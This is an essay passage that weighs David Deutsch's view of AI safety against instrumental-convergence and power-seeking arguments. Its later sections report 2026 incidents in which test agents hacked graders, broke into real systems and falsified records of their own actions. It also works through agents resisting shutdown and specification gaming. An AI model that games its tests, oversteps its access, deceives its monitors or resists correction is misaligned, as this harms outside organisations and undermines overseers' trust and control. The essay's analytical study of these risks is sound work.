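Part of the argument applies to a system that is not a person. People can run such a system themselves, and they don't need surgery to benefit from it. If a program is dangerous because it works quickly, people can use other quick programs to watch it. This gives some protection, but the owner then has to trust the watching program. The part about persuasion doesn't apply. If a non-creative optimizer began to go wrong, its owners couldn't argue with it, even while it was only five years ahead of them, and would have to reprogram it or stop it.

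Deutsch's argument about copies depends even more on the system being a person. Joel Hellermark, who runs Sana and hosts *Strange Loop*, asked him whether a billion intelligences at Deutsch's own level wouldn't be a massive advantage for humanity. "I think having two might be an advantage," Deutsch replied. He argued that people are economically valuable because they differ from one another, and that a billion copies of him would all want the same dream job. He also argued that an AGI would in general not want to clone itself, because it would need another computer and the owner's permission to occupy it permanently, as a recipient keeps a donated kidney.

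He contrasted this with Microsoft Word. Anyone who has one copy of Word can make a billion at practically no cost, and the company's problem is stopping them. An AI agent that is not a person is like Word in this respect, because it has no dream job to protect and no reluctance to share. Its owner might find a thousand identical copies very useful, for example to answer a thousand letters at once. The copies still need computers, and Deutsch notes that AIs use up resources as AGIs do, but the cost of computing is the only one of his limits that still applies.

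### Waiting for experiments

Deutsch considers runaway self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and surpasses everyone within days or hours, one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. He says in Walker's dialogue that people who believe it imagine the system improving its own hardware. To do that, the system would have to do science, which requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Pinker made the same point about medicine, where nobody can find out whether a treatment works without running a trial. On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch gives the example of an astronomer who would need three years of data from a satellite even with faster computers.

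This reason depends less than Deutsch's others on whether the system is a person. A program that blindly searched a million designs for a better chip would also have to wait for someone to make and test one.

The argument is weaker where progress doesn't require physical experiments. Deutsch accepts that a pure mathematician who could think ten times as fast would get ten times as much thinking done. Software is often closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because a programmer can test a new version of a program on the computer it runs on, sometimes in minutes. Deutsch told Harris that an AGI would be a program, not a machine, and that creative programs could design better programs. So the need for experiments would slow improvements in chips more than improvements in the programs that run on them.

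It also concerns only how fast a system gains ability. If an AI took twenty years to become as capable as the one in the runaway story, people would have the great advantage of twenty years to notice what it was like and respond. But it would end up just as capable, and whether it was safe would depend on how they had used the time.

### AI that is not a person

Deutsch does address the safety of ordinary AI. Around 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher, estimated that about 300 people worked on AI or machine learning for every one who worked on AGI safety, and Walker asked his two guests whether that ratio was right. Deutsch said that an AGI safety researcher today is a bit like a starship safety researcher, because nobody knows what technology a starship would use or, therefore, what could go wrong with it. He called AI safety a completely different and "much more boring" issue.

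Deutsch's example was the driverless car. People want it to be safe, and apparently killing fewer people than ordinary cars do isn't enough. They may want it to kill ten or a hundred times fewer. They will settle the criterion by political debate, and engineers can then build cars to meet it. He expects accidents, as with every new technology, and recalled that an early steam locomotive killed a member of Parliament on the day of its public demonstration. He also expects arguments that statistics won't settle. A car might be a hundred times safer than a human driver and still kill somebody in a horrible way that no human driver would, and he thinks it can be reasonable to reject the car for that reason.

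Pinker goes further and doubts that safety should be a separate subject. He regards brakes and a steering wheel as part of what a car is, because a car has to go where the driver wants. He thinks most safety is like this, though an airbag is an extra. He says that just as the engineers who make a bicycle tyre hold air also keep it from bursting, every AI researcher should be a safety researcher, since a useful AI has to serve human needs, including the need not to be harmed. Deutsch agreed completely. Pinker would also rather build AIs as tools than as agents or rivals.

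This is a sensible account of what good engineers aim for, but it isn't evidence that they will achieve it. A tyre that bursts is a bad tyre by definition, yet many tyres have burst. Similarly, a company could agree that a harmful AI is a bad product and still unknowingly sell one.

Walker also raised the concern that even if most developers are careful, the worst or least competent ones might not be, and a race could reward whoever cuts corners. Pinker answered that building a sophisticated system takes a large network of people working under the ordinary constraints of any company. He doubted that a teenager in a basement could defeat all the technology companies and governments combined. But he admitted that somebody might use AI to engineer a supervirus, and that nobody knows whether the defenders would outsmart such people. He dismissed the story of an AI that cures cancer by exterminating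 humanity as preposterous. He thought the real safety problems would become apparent as people develop particular systems and see what harm they do. Deutsch said he totally agreed with all this, as long as they were still talking about AI and not AGI. Elsewhere in the dialogue, he says that enemies of civilisation already put us in serious danger.

Deutsch recognises that AI that is not a person can kill people, that society should set standards for it, and that malicious people may use it. But he gives no reason to think that the harm will stay on the scale of road accidents. A driverless car has one task, and the police can count the deaths it causes, whereas an agent that will attempt any task its user types in has no obvious worst case. Ordinary engineering may still make such an agent safe, but the comparison with cars doesn't establish that.

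Deutsch also does not believe that something must understand the world to transform it. He told Cowen that the genes of blue-green algae, which contain no explanations, have changed the surface of the Earth more than human knowledge has so far. A few molecules that could capture the energy of sunlight appeared about two billion years ago. Their descendants filled the atmosphere with oxygen, removed almost all of its carbon dioxide, and produced the world's iron ore and limestone. The algae are a poor model of an AI accident because they had an immense amount of time and no people to oppose them. Still, by Deutsch's own account, a lack of explanatory knowledge does not limit how large a system's effects can be.

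### How a follower restates the position

Much of the essay that describes language models as remixing their training text follows Deutsch closely. Its writer believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, but changed their mind largely because of him. The essay treats a true AGI as a person with a right to property and freedom. It recommends cooperation, arguing that attempts to dominate thinking beings lead to rebellion.

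The essay makes a stronger claim about morality than Deutsch does. It argues that a mind that surpassed us intellectually should also surpass us morally, provided its reasoning was genuine, and that it is contradictory to imagine a superintelligence that masters physics but can't see why murder is wrong. Deutsch told Harris only that an AGI would start from our values and try to improve them, and that things might still go badly.

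The essay covers AI that is not a person much more briefly. It predicts that AI systems will automate narrow cognitive tasks and remain powerful tools for human creativity, without causing lasting unemployment. It mentions an optimizer only to say that a real AGI wouldn't be a scaled-up one. It doesn't discuss agents, or people who want a powerful tool in order to hurt others. Deutsch and Pinker do bring up such people, and neither suggests that calling AI a tool is enough to deal with the threat they pose.

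## Why might a system that is not a person be dangerous?

Researchers who worry about AI mostly ask what a system can bring about, not whether it is a person. Since about 2007 they have argued that a capable enough system with almost any fixed goal would have reasons to keep running and gather resources, and that people could be in its way.

### Intelligence as optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risk from AI, defines intelligence without mentioning understanding. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts with a Toyota Corolla. It has about 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways of arranging them would make a car. Its designers hit a tiny target in a vast space of possibilities, and he proposes to measure how tiny. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high, in the system's order of preference, as the one it achieved, and compare that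 with the number of all possible outcomes:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A system that achieves a one-in-a-million result therefore has about 20 bits of power, since 2^20 is slightly over a million.

A system can have a "preference" in this sense without having feelings. Yudkowsky finds it useful to call a process an optimizer whenever we can predict the outcome better from its goal than from its inner workings. For example, someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Natural selection is also an optimizer in this sense, and so is the blind search for a spaceship design with Deutsch's oracle. If that search tried a million designs, it would have roughly 20 bits of optimization power.

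A reader objected that this measure ignores time and resources, so trying everything would usually count as the best method. Yudkowsky had already suggested in the post that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used, which is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards. Six weeks later, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he settled on "efficient cross-domain optimization". Deep Blue doesn't meet this definition because it works in only one domain. But he thinks power alone decides whether an AI can do harm on a global scale. He writes that calling an AI mechanical and "not really intelligent" makes no difference if its output wipes out humanity.

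Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make a similar point, that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. Their example is the leading chess programs, which show that a machine can pursue a goal without being conscious. But these programs control only moves in a chess game, so they don't show that such a machine can reshape the world.

Yudkowsky does care whether an AI is a person, but for ethical reasons. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of his December 2008 post *Nonsentient Optimizers*, it might be better to build an AI that is definitely not a person, because this would simplify many ethical questions and nobody should create a new kind of person lightly. So he was considering that people might deliberately build the kind of system for which Deutsch has no separate name.

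In the comments on *Optimization*, a reader called Roko raised an objection much like Deutsch's. He argued that a car designer can already describe every important property of the finished car, whereas a process that changes its own concepts as it goes is fundamentally different. Yudkowsky answered that such a process is still finding new paths to the same goals. People who dig miles underground for geothermal energy to light their homes want the same thing as candle-makers, but they get it through parts of nature that candle-makers never suspected. This is a good defence of the measure, which depends only on results. But Deutsch would deny that anything other than a person could have thought of geothermal energy, and Yudkowsky's answer doesn't show otherwise.

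### Almost any goal

If intelligence is skill at reaching a goal, it needn't determine what the goal is. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning one that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. He thinks these would be easier to build than an AI with human values.

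Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that anyone knows how to give a machine a goal of their choosing.

A traditional objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and so want to do it. The economist and critic Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a list of Yudkowsky's theses. One of them, orthogonality, includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". Internalism is roughly the view that anyone who sees that an act is right is thereby moved to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

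Bostrom's version is compatible with internalism. Even if moral facts move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom even considers an optimization process with nothing we would call beliefs or desires, which is much further from a person than a language model seems to be.

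### The same means for many goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a harmless goal doesn't make a system harmless. Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in March 2008, and his transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess robot. He says that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. It doesn't need to fear death to do this. It can't play chess when it is off, so it gives a very low score to anything that leads to its being turned off. Omohundro says it doesn't matter what the goal is, or whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or some other design.

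Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means would help a system achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides survival, he lists keeping the same final goals, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. Even a system that wants exactly 32 paper clips might keep acquiring resources after making them, to keep recounting them, if it had nothing better to do and recounting had no downside.

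Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble for their other plans, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's account of self-preservation doesn't require a self either. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

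Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. A system chooses actions according to how well they serve some goal.
2. However capable it is, the goal may be one that takes no account of people.
3. For most goals, it helps to stay in operation and to have more resources.
4. The system is capable enough to find and carry out the actions that secure these things.
5. People may want to switch it off, or need the same resources.
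6. So, unless its designers prevent it, the system will tend to act against people's interests.

None of the premises mentions consciousness, a self, or the ability to create explanations. The abstract of another of Omohundro's papers, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), does list creativity as one of four drives that he expects self-improving systems to exhibit. But he concludes that such systems will have this drive, and doesn't assume it to derive the other three.

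Deutsch has the most room to object to the fourth premise, because finding some of those actions might take creativity. The premise also explains why chess engines have never behaved like Omohundro's robot. An engine searches only positions on a board, which don't include being unplugged. Omohundro's robot has to be able to predict how its actions will affect the world, including the machine it runs on. An agent that can use a computer, and whose training text describes servers, passwords and off switches, comes much closer to having this ability than a chess engine does.

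Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to become more consistent. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro argues that a system that could inspect itself would remove such faults until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economics. Bostrom is more cautious, because inconsistent preferences do little harm unless somebody exploits them, and better thinking isn't always worth the time and resources it takes. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

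### A small example

The third premise is partly supported by counting the final states an agent can reach. Suppose an operator is about to switch an agent off. The agent can let this happen, which leads to one final state, or continue and reach any one of three others. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four states independently from the same distribution, and assume that no two rewards are equal.

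Nothing distinguishes the four draws, so each state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. Being off is therefore the best outcome with probability 1/4, and continuing leads to the best outcome with probability 3/4. If there are *n* other states, then

P(continuing leads to the best outcome) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

The figure is 90 per cent with nine other states and 99 per cent with 99. The agent doesn't value survival itself, but being off is only one outcome, and continuing keeps all the others available.

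The agent also has to be able to choose among the three states. Suppose instead that continuing would land it in one of them at random, and that all rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of the three rewards is as likely to be below the reward for stopping as above it, so continuing would be the better choice only half the time. An agent with little control over what happens next therefore has much less reason to continue.

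The example's 3/4 figure also assumes that the rewards for all four states come from the same distribution. It does not apply if the designers give a high reward to being off whenever the operator presses the button.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for a large class of situations. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent's actions move it between states with known probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time.

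They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In the small example, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose any of the other three has power 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

The proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, swapping the off state's reward with another state's gives a function that makes continuing best. Different functions stay different after the swap, so among all the ways of rearranging the same rewards, those that make being off best can't outnumber those that make continuing best. For example, four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, of which six put the highest reward on the off state and 18 put it on another state.

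Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is about to catch the player, one direction leads to "game over" and the others eventually lead to thousands of possible outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score. By the same reasoning, such agents tend to avoid being shut down.

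This isn't true by definition, because gaining power can be a detour. In a small environment in the paper, one route leads to more power than another but is the best route for only a third of evenly distributed rewards.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. They concern optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. The theorems also give equal weight to every way of rearranging the rewards among states, but developers don't choose goals at random. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. It also states that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

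*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It requires only that a system's decision-making be retargetable, meaning that for every setting that leads the system to a smaller set of outcomes, several others lead it to a larger set. If each such setting has *n* counterparts, and no two settings share a counterpart, then the settings that lead to the larger set outnumber those that lead to the smaller one by at least *n* to 1. One example compares a single opening move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old adventure game, with four others. A simple reward-maximizer is retargetable from the single move to the other four, so at least four times as many arrangements of rewards favour one of the four as favour the single move. A rule that always picks the same move, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

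Retargetability resembles what Deutsch calls obedience, since the owner of an obedient program can replace its goal with another. Turner and Tadepalli argue that this flexibility, which makes a general AI agent useful, can also make it tend to seek power. Their theorem may not apply to a system that only performs one harmless routine, but it plausibly applies to one that will attempt whatever its user types in.

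But "tend" is a weaker claim here than it seems, because even a rule that picks an outcome completely at random is retargetable in the paper's sense. Such a rule lands in the larger set more often, though nobody would say it was seeking power. The theorem is about the number of settings, not how likely any particular setting is. The paper also notes that a trained system may not pursue the reward that its developers used. Reward changes the program during training, but the finished program may generalise in some other way in new situations. So even a developer who knew the reward function exactly couldn't use the theorems to predict what the program would do.

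### A bias or a prediction?

Much of the recent criticism accepts the pattern but questions how much anyone can infer from it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who argues that randomly selected desires produce only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. The small example supports him, because a quarter of the possible goals still favour being off, and we can't tell from that fraction which kind of goal a given agent has.

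Bostrom can reply that he claimed only that *many* agents are *likely* to pursue these means. A bias could also cause trouble if there were many agents. If ten agents had goals drawn independently, as in the example, the chance that all ten would do best by being switched off is (1/4)^10, or slightly less than one in a million. But real agents are not independent like this. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so they might all accept being switched off, or all resist it.

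Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the convergence thesis and that none of the leading defences, including the theorems, establishes it. This seems right about the theorems. They show that for most goals an agent would do better if it kept more options. To conclude that it would disempower humanity, we would also have to know that it could, and that trying would serve its goal better than cooperating, even given the risk of losing to its operators.

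Several of the original claims are weaker than the version Thorstad attacks. Omohundro says the drives he describes will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open that developers might counteract them. Bostrom says that an AI built to calculate digits of pi may behave well as long as cooperation gets it more digits, but that its behaviour would turn sinister once it expected to get more by destroying humanity. These qualifications make the argument easier to defend, but they also make it a warning about what might happen under certain conditions. A developer could reasonably take that warning seriously without believing that disaster is likely.

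Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. For example, a well-equipped laboratory may give more power than a large sum of money to someone who wants a vaccine, but the money probably gives more to someone who wants to win an election.

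Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controlled almost everything would not have to choose between resources such as money and a laboratory, because it would have both. On his view, the argument is more useful for thinking about a system that could take over the world than about an office agent that files invoices. Whether a non-creative optimizer could ever be in a position to take over is a separate question. The dispute continues, and *The Veto Variable*, from September 2026, still builds on the convergence thesis while acknowledging limits to its scope.

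### The thermostat

Deutsch and Pinker come close to this argument in Walker's dialogue. Pinker's view that goals are independent of intelligence is in effect the orthogonality thesis. When Pinker asks why a creative machine would need freedom to change its goals, Deutsch says that goals are a matter of morality. Pinker answers that they aren't necessarily, because a system can have a goal the way a thermostat does. Deutsch replies, "That's an example of a non-creative system", and returns to creative ones.

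This reply is reasonable if the subject is AGI. But Deutsch's reason for rejecting the orthogonality thesis, that a creative mind must be able to revise its goals, applies only to persons. It gives him no grounds to reject the thesis for a thermostat, a chess engine or any other non-creative system. A chess engine, for example, cannot judge whether its goal is sensible. If a programmer reversed the sign of its score, the same search would select moves that lead to its own checkmate.

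A non-creative optimizer won't come to doubt its goal, however well it plans. The hope that a more intelligent system would also have better values therefore has least support in the case that worries alignment researchers. Omohundro expects almost all advanced systems to protect their goals from change. Deutsch could use his distinction between AI and AGI to object that people often welcome such a change when they find a better idea. That objection doesn't apply to an optimizer that has no better ideas about what its goal should be, and such an optimizer may plan around its owner's attempts to correct it.

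Pinker is reassured by the same independence of goals and intelligence. He says a machine won't crave freedom unless somebody programs it to. Bostrom and Omohundro could agree, since their pi calculator doesn't crave freedom either. It would keep itself running only because it can't calculate digits when it is off. Some people suspect that fears of power-seeking come from imagining machines as human, and Turner and colleagues cite a debate between Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as one source for this suspicion. The theorems are a fairly good answer to it, whatever their other limits, because they assume nothing human about the agent.

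Deutsch still has an answer about ability. He told Pinker that a machine that can't change its values eventually gets stuck. If that's right, only systems that can change their goals could reach the highest levels of intelligence, so the orthogonality thesis is wrong about "more or less any level of intelligence". Below that limit, a non-creative system could still be very capable and have any goal at all. Deutsch doesn't say how high the limit is, and we can't work it out from the uranium example.

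## Does an obedient program do what people want?

Deutsch can answer the worry that a capable machine might have a harmful goal by saying that a program that is not a person takes its goals from people and obeys them. In a 2022 interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*, he said that an AI must do what its programmers made it to do, and that AIs manage this better than humans, who are fundamentally disobedient. Peter Werkhoven, TNO's chief scientific officer, asked whether an AI could learn to behave morally. Deutsch thought that its moral behaviour would contain only what the programmer had put in, and that it would carry out other people's moral judgements "like a slave".

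On this view, we should worry about the people who give the orders. But "obedient" can mean at least four things, and a program that is perfectly obedient in one sense can be useless or harmful in another.

### Four kinds of obedience

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to make its payroll program pass all of its automatic tests. The agent deletes the tests that the program fails, and reports that every remaining test passes. Whether it obeyed depends on what the word means:

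1. Executing its code. The agent did this, because a computer carries out whatever program is running on it unless the hardware fails.
2. Pursuing what its training rewarded. It did this too, if its developers had trained it by rewarding it whenever tests passed.
3. Following the instruction. It did so to the letter, though it wouldn't have if the firm had added that the tests must stay as they were.
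4. Serving the interest of whoever gave the instruction. It failed, because the firm wanted to pay its staff correctly.

By "obedient", Deutsch means that a program's standard of success comes from outside it. This requires more than executing its code. A computer virus does that, and an AGI would too, so that kind of obedience is too weak to reassure anyone. But even a standard from outside the program can differ from the one its owner had in mind. To feel safe with a capable agent, people need it to follow their instructions or, better, to serve their interests, and Deutsch gives no argument that an obedient program will do either.

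The four kinds of obedience are hard to tell apart in a chess engine, because its programmers write the goal of checkmate into the code and the user normally wants to win. Developers train a language-model agent by rewarding some of its outputs and not others, which adjusts the model until it produces more of the rewarded kind, so nobody writes the rules that the agent follows. Deutsch himself told Werkhoven that rules don't completely control AIs, because "we don't know what rules to give them".

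He also compared teaching an AI to behave well to training a dog. A guide dog, he said, does its job better than a human would, because a human is less dedicated and eventually makes a mistake. The comparison is good, but a dog learns what its trainer rewards, which isn't always what the trainer meant to teach. An owner who gives a dog a biscuit whenever it gets off the sofa may teach it to climb on more often.

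### The program that passes every test

Alignment researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated measure but fails at what the measure was meant to capture. They often call it reward hacking when it happens in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from about a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

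Training can produce a program that passes its tests without doing what its developers want. Suppose developers have 20 automatic tests for a payroll program. One program calculates pay but gets two unusual cases wrong, so it passes 18. Another can't calculate anybody's pay, but it detects when a test is running and prints the expected answer, so it passes all 20. If the developers keep whichever program scores higher, they will keep the second one.

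A program can learn to cheat without anyone intending it. A model makes many attempts during training, and if one of them includes a trick that the scoring program misses, training makes the trick more likely. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, explained the behaviour of OpenAI's agents this way in a September 2026 essay. "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

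The obvious remedy is to look for cheating. Suppose a checker gives zero to any program it catches, and it catches a cheat with probability *p*. The cheating program then scores 20(1 − *p*) on average, which still beats the honest program if

20(1 − *p*) > 18, that is, if *p* < 0.1

So a checker that catches one cheat in five is good enough here. But if the tests are so hard that an honest program passes only five, cheating works better than honesty unless the checker catches at least three quarters of it. If an honest program can't pass any of them, even a cheat that nearly always gets caught does better, unless the developers also give credit for reporting that the task can't be done. Cheating should therefore be most common on the hardest tasks.

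OpenAI found a real case like the example. It had asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the system that was testing it, obtained the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, included a brief question about whether this was allowed. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training had reinforced it.

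None of this is disobedience in Deutsch's sense, which means choosing one's own goals. The cheating payroll program has no preference about payroll, and it meets its makers' criterion more fully than the honest program does. Deutsch can therefore fairly say that such a program is no step towards a person. But by the same reasoning, the fact that it doesn't choose its own goals is no evidence that it will do what anybody wants.

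### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access.

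Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

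OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. About 700 of those took part in the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began.

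The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours they had discovered how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they came to believe that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had found the flag in the approved way, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed by just handing in its flag. OpenAI says the agents' efforts didn't improve their scores at all. It puts more weight than the investigators do on agents looking for solutions online, but on either account the agents were trying to cheat.

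Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of the 198 were probably impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody can break into about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs through the intended flaw. They had not realised this when they chose the programs.

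The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and a warning that any other approach would fail, so they weren't simply taking their instructions too literally. Many recognised in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. They executed their code and did the kind of thing that training had rewarded, but they didn't follow the instruction or serve OpenAI's interests.

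Some of the agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that other agents could learn something about the scorer. OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes the habit of communicating spread from them to agents that were supposed to work alone. The agents seem to have been following a collection of habits that had worked in training, even where those habits no longer worked, rather than each simply pursuing its own score. Predicting what such a system will do next would require knowing those habits, and OpenAI discovered many of them only afterwards.

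The investigators couldn't read so many long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators suspect that this made the attackers look better behaved or better organised than they were. The investigators didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the attackers would have done anything worse.

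Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But they did learn to falsify entries in the records of their own actions, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contain such entries. Those that investigators found were small trials of a technique the agents meant to use on the scorer. This is a little reassuring about the agents' motives, but less so about the records, which people would also need in order to find out what an agent had done.

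### Tests at AISI and Anthropic

Later in July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own, which it describes in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had run seven models through a cybersecurity exercise on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs it found a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that nobody had authorised. Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

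That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

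AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. A mistake in some prompts also made it appear to agents that the exercise had no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain what they did, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI isn't yet sure when the agents understood that the people were real.

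In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes AISI's cases as "genie behavior". The term suits them because a genie grants the wish as worded and ignores everything the wisher took for granted. It suits the Hugging Face case less well, because the agents there broke an explicit rule.

After the news about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they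 were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | When it met evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, the oldest | Broke into one company in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
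| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model, the newest | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the computers as proof that somebody had staged the scene, although the date was correct. Anthropic is somewhat hopeful because its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

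Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This seems fair for most of the runs, since the models were following an instruction to break in and wrongly believed that nothing around them was real. But they still did harm while doing what they were told. OpenAI's agents did harm while breaking a rule, so an owner who relies on obedience alone can't prevent both kinds of harm.

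### Disclosures from September to November 2026

More cases emerged through the autumn. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) adds Google and Meta to the list of companies whose models had got into real computer systems without permission during tests. Both companies traced the problem to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta's model changed another company's internal systems. OpenAI, meanwhile, had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them.

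By 16 October OpenAI's public list of incidents had 19 entries. Forlini describes one in which a model doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its access. Its chain of thought repeatedly included questions about whether this was ethical. An AI grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct, which is the kind of reward Bengio had described. In another case a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was effectively abandoned. On 6 October a grader, a model used to assess other models, tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

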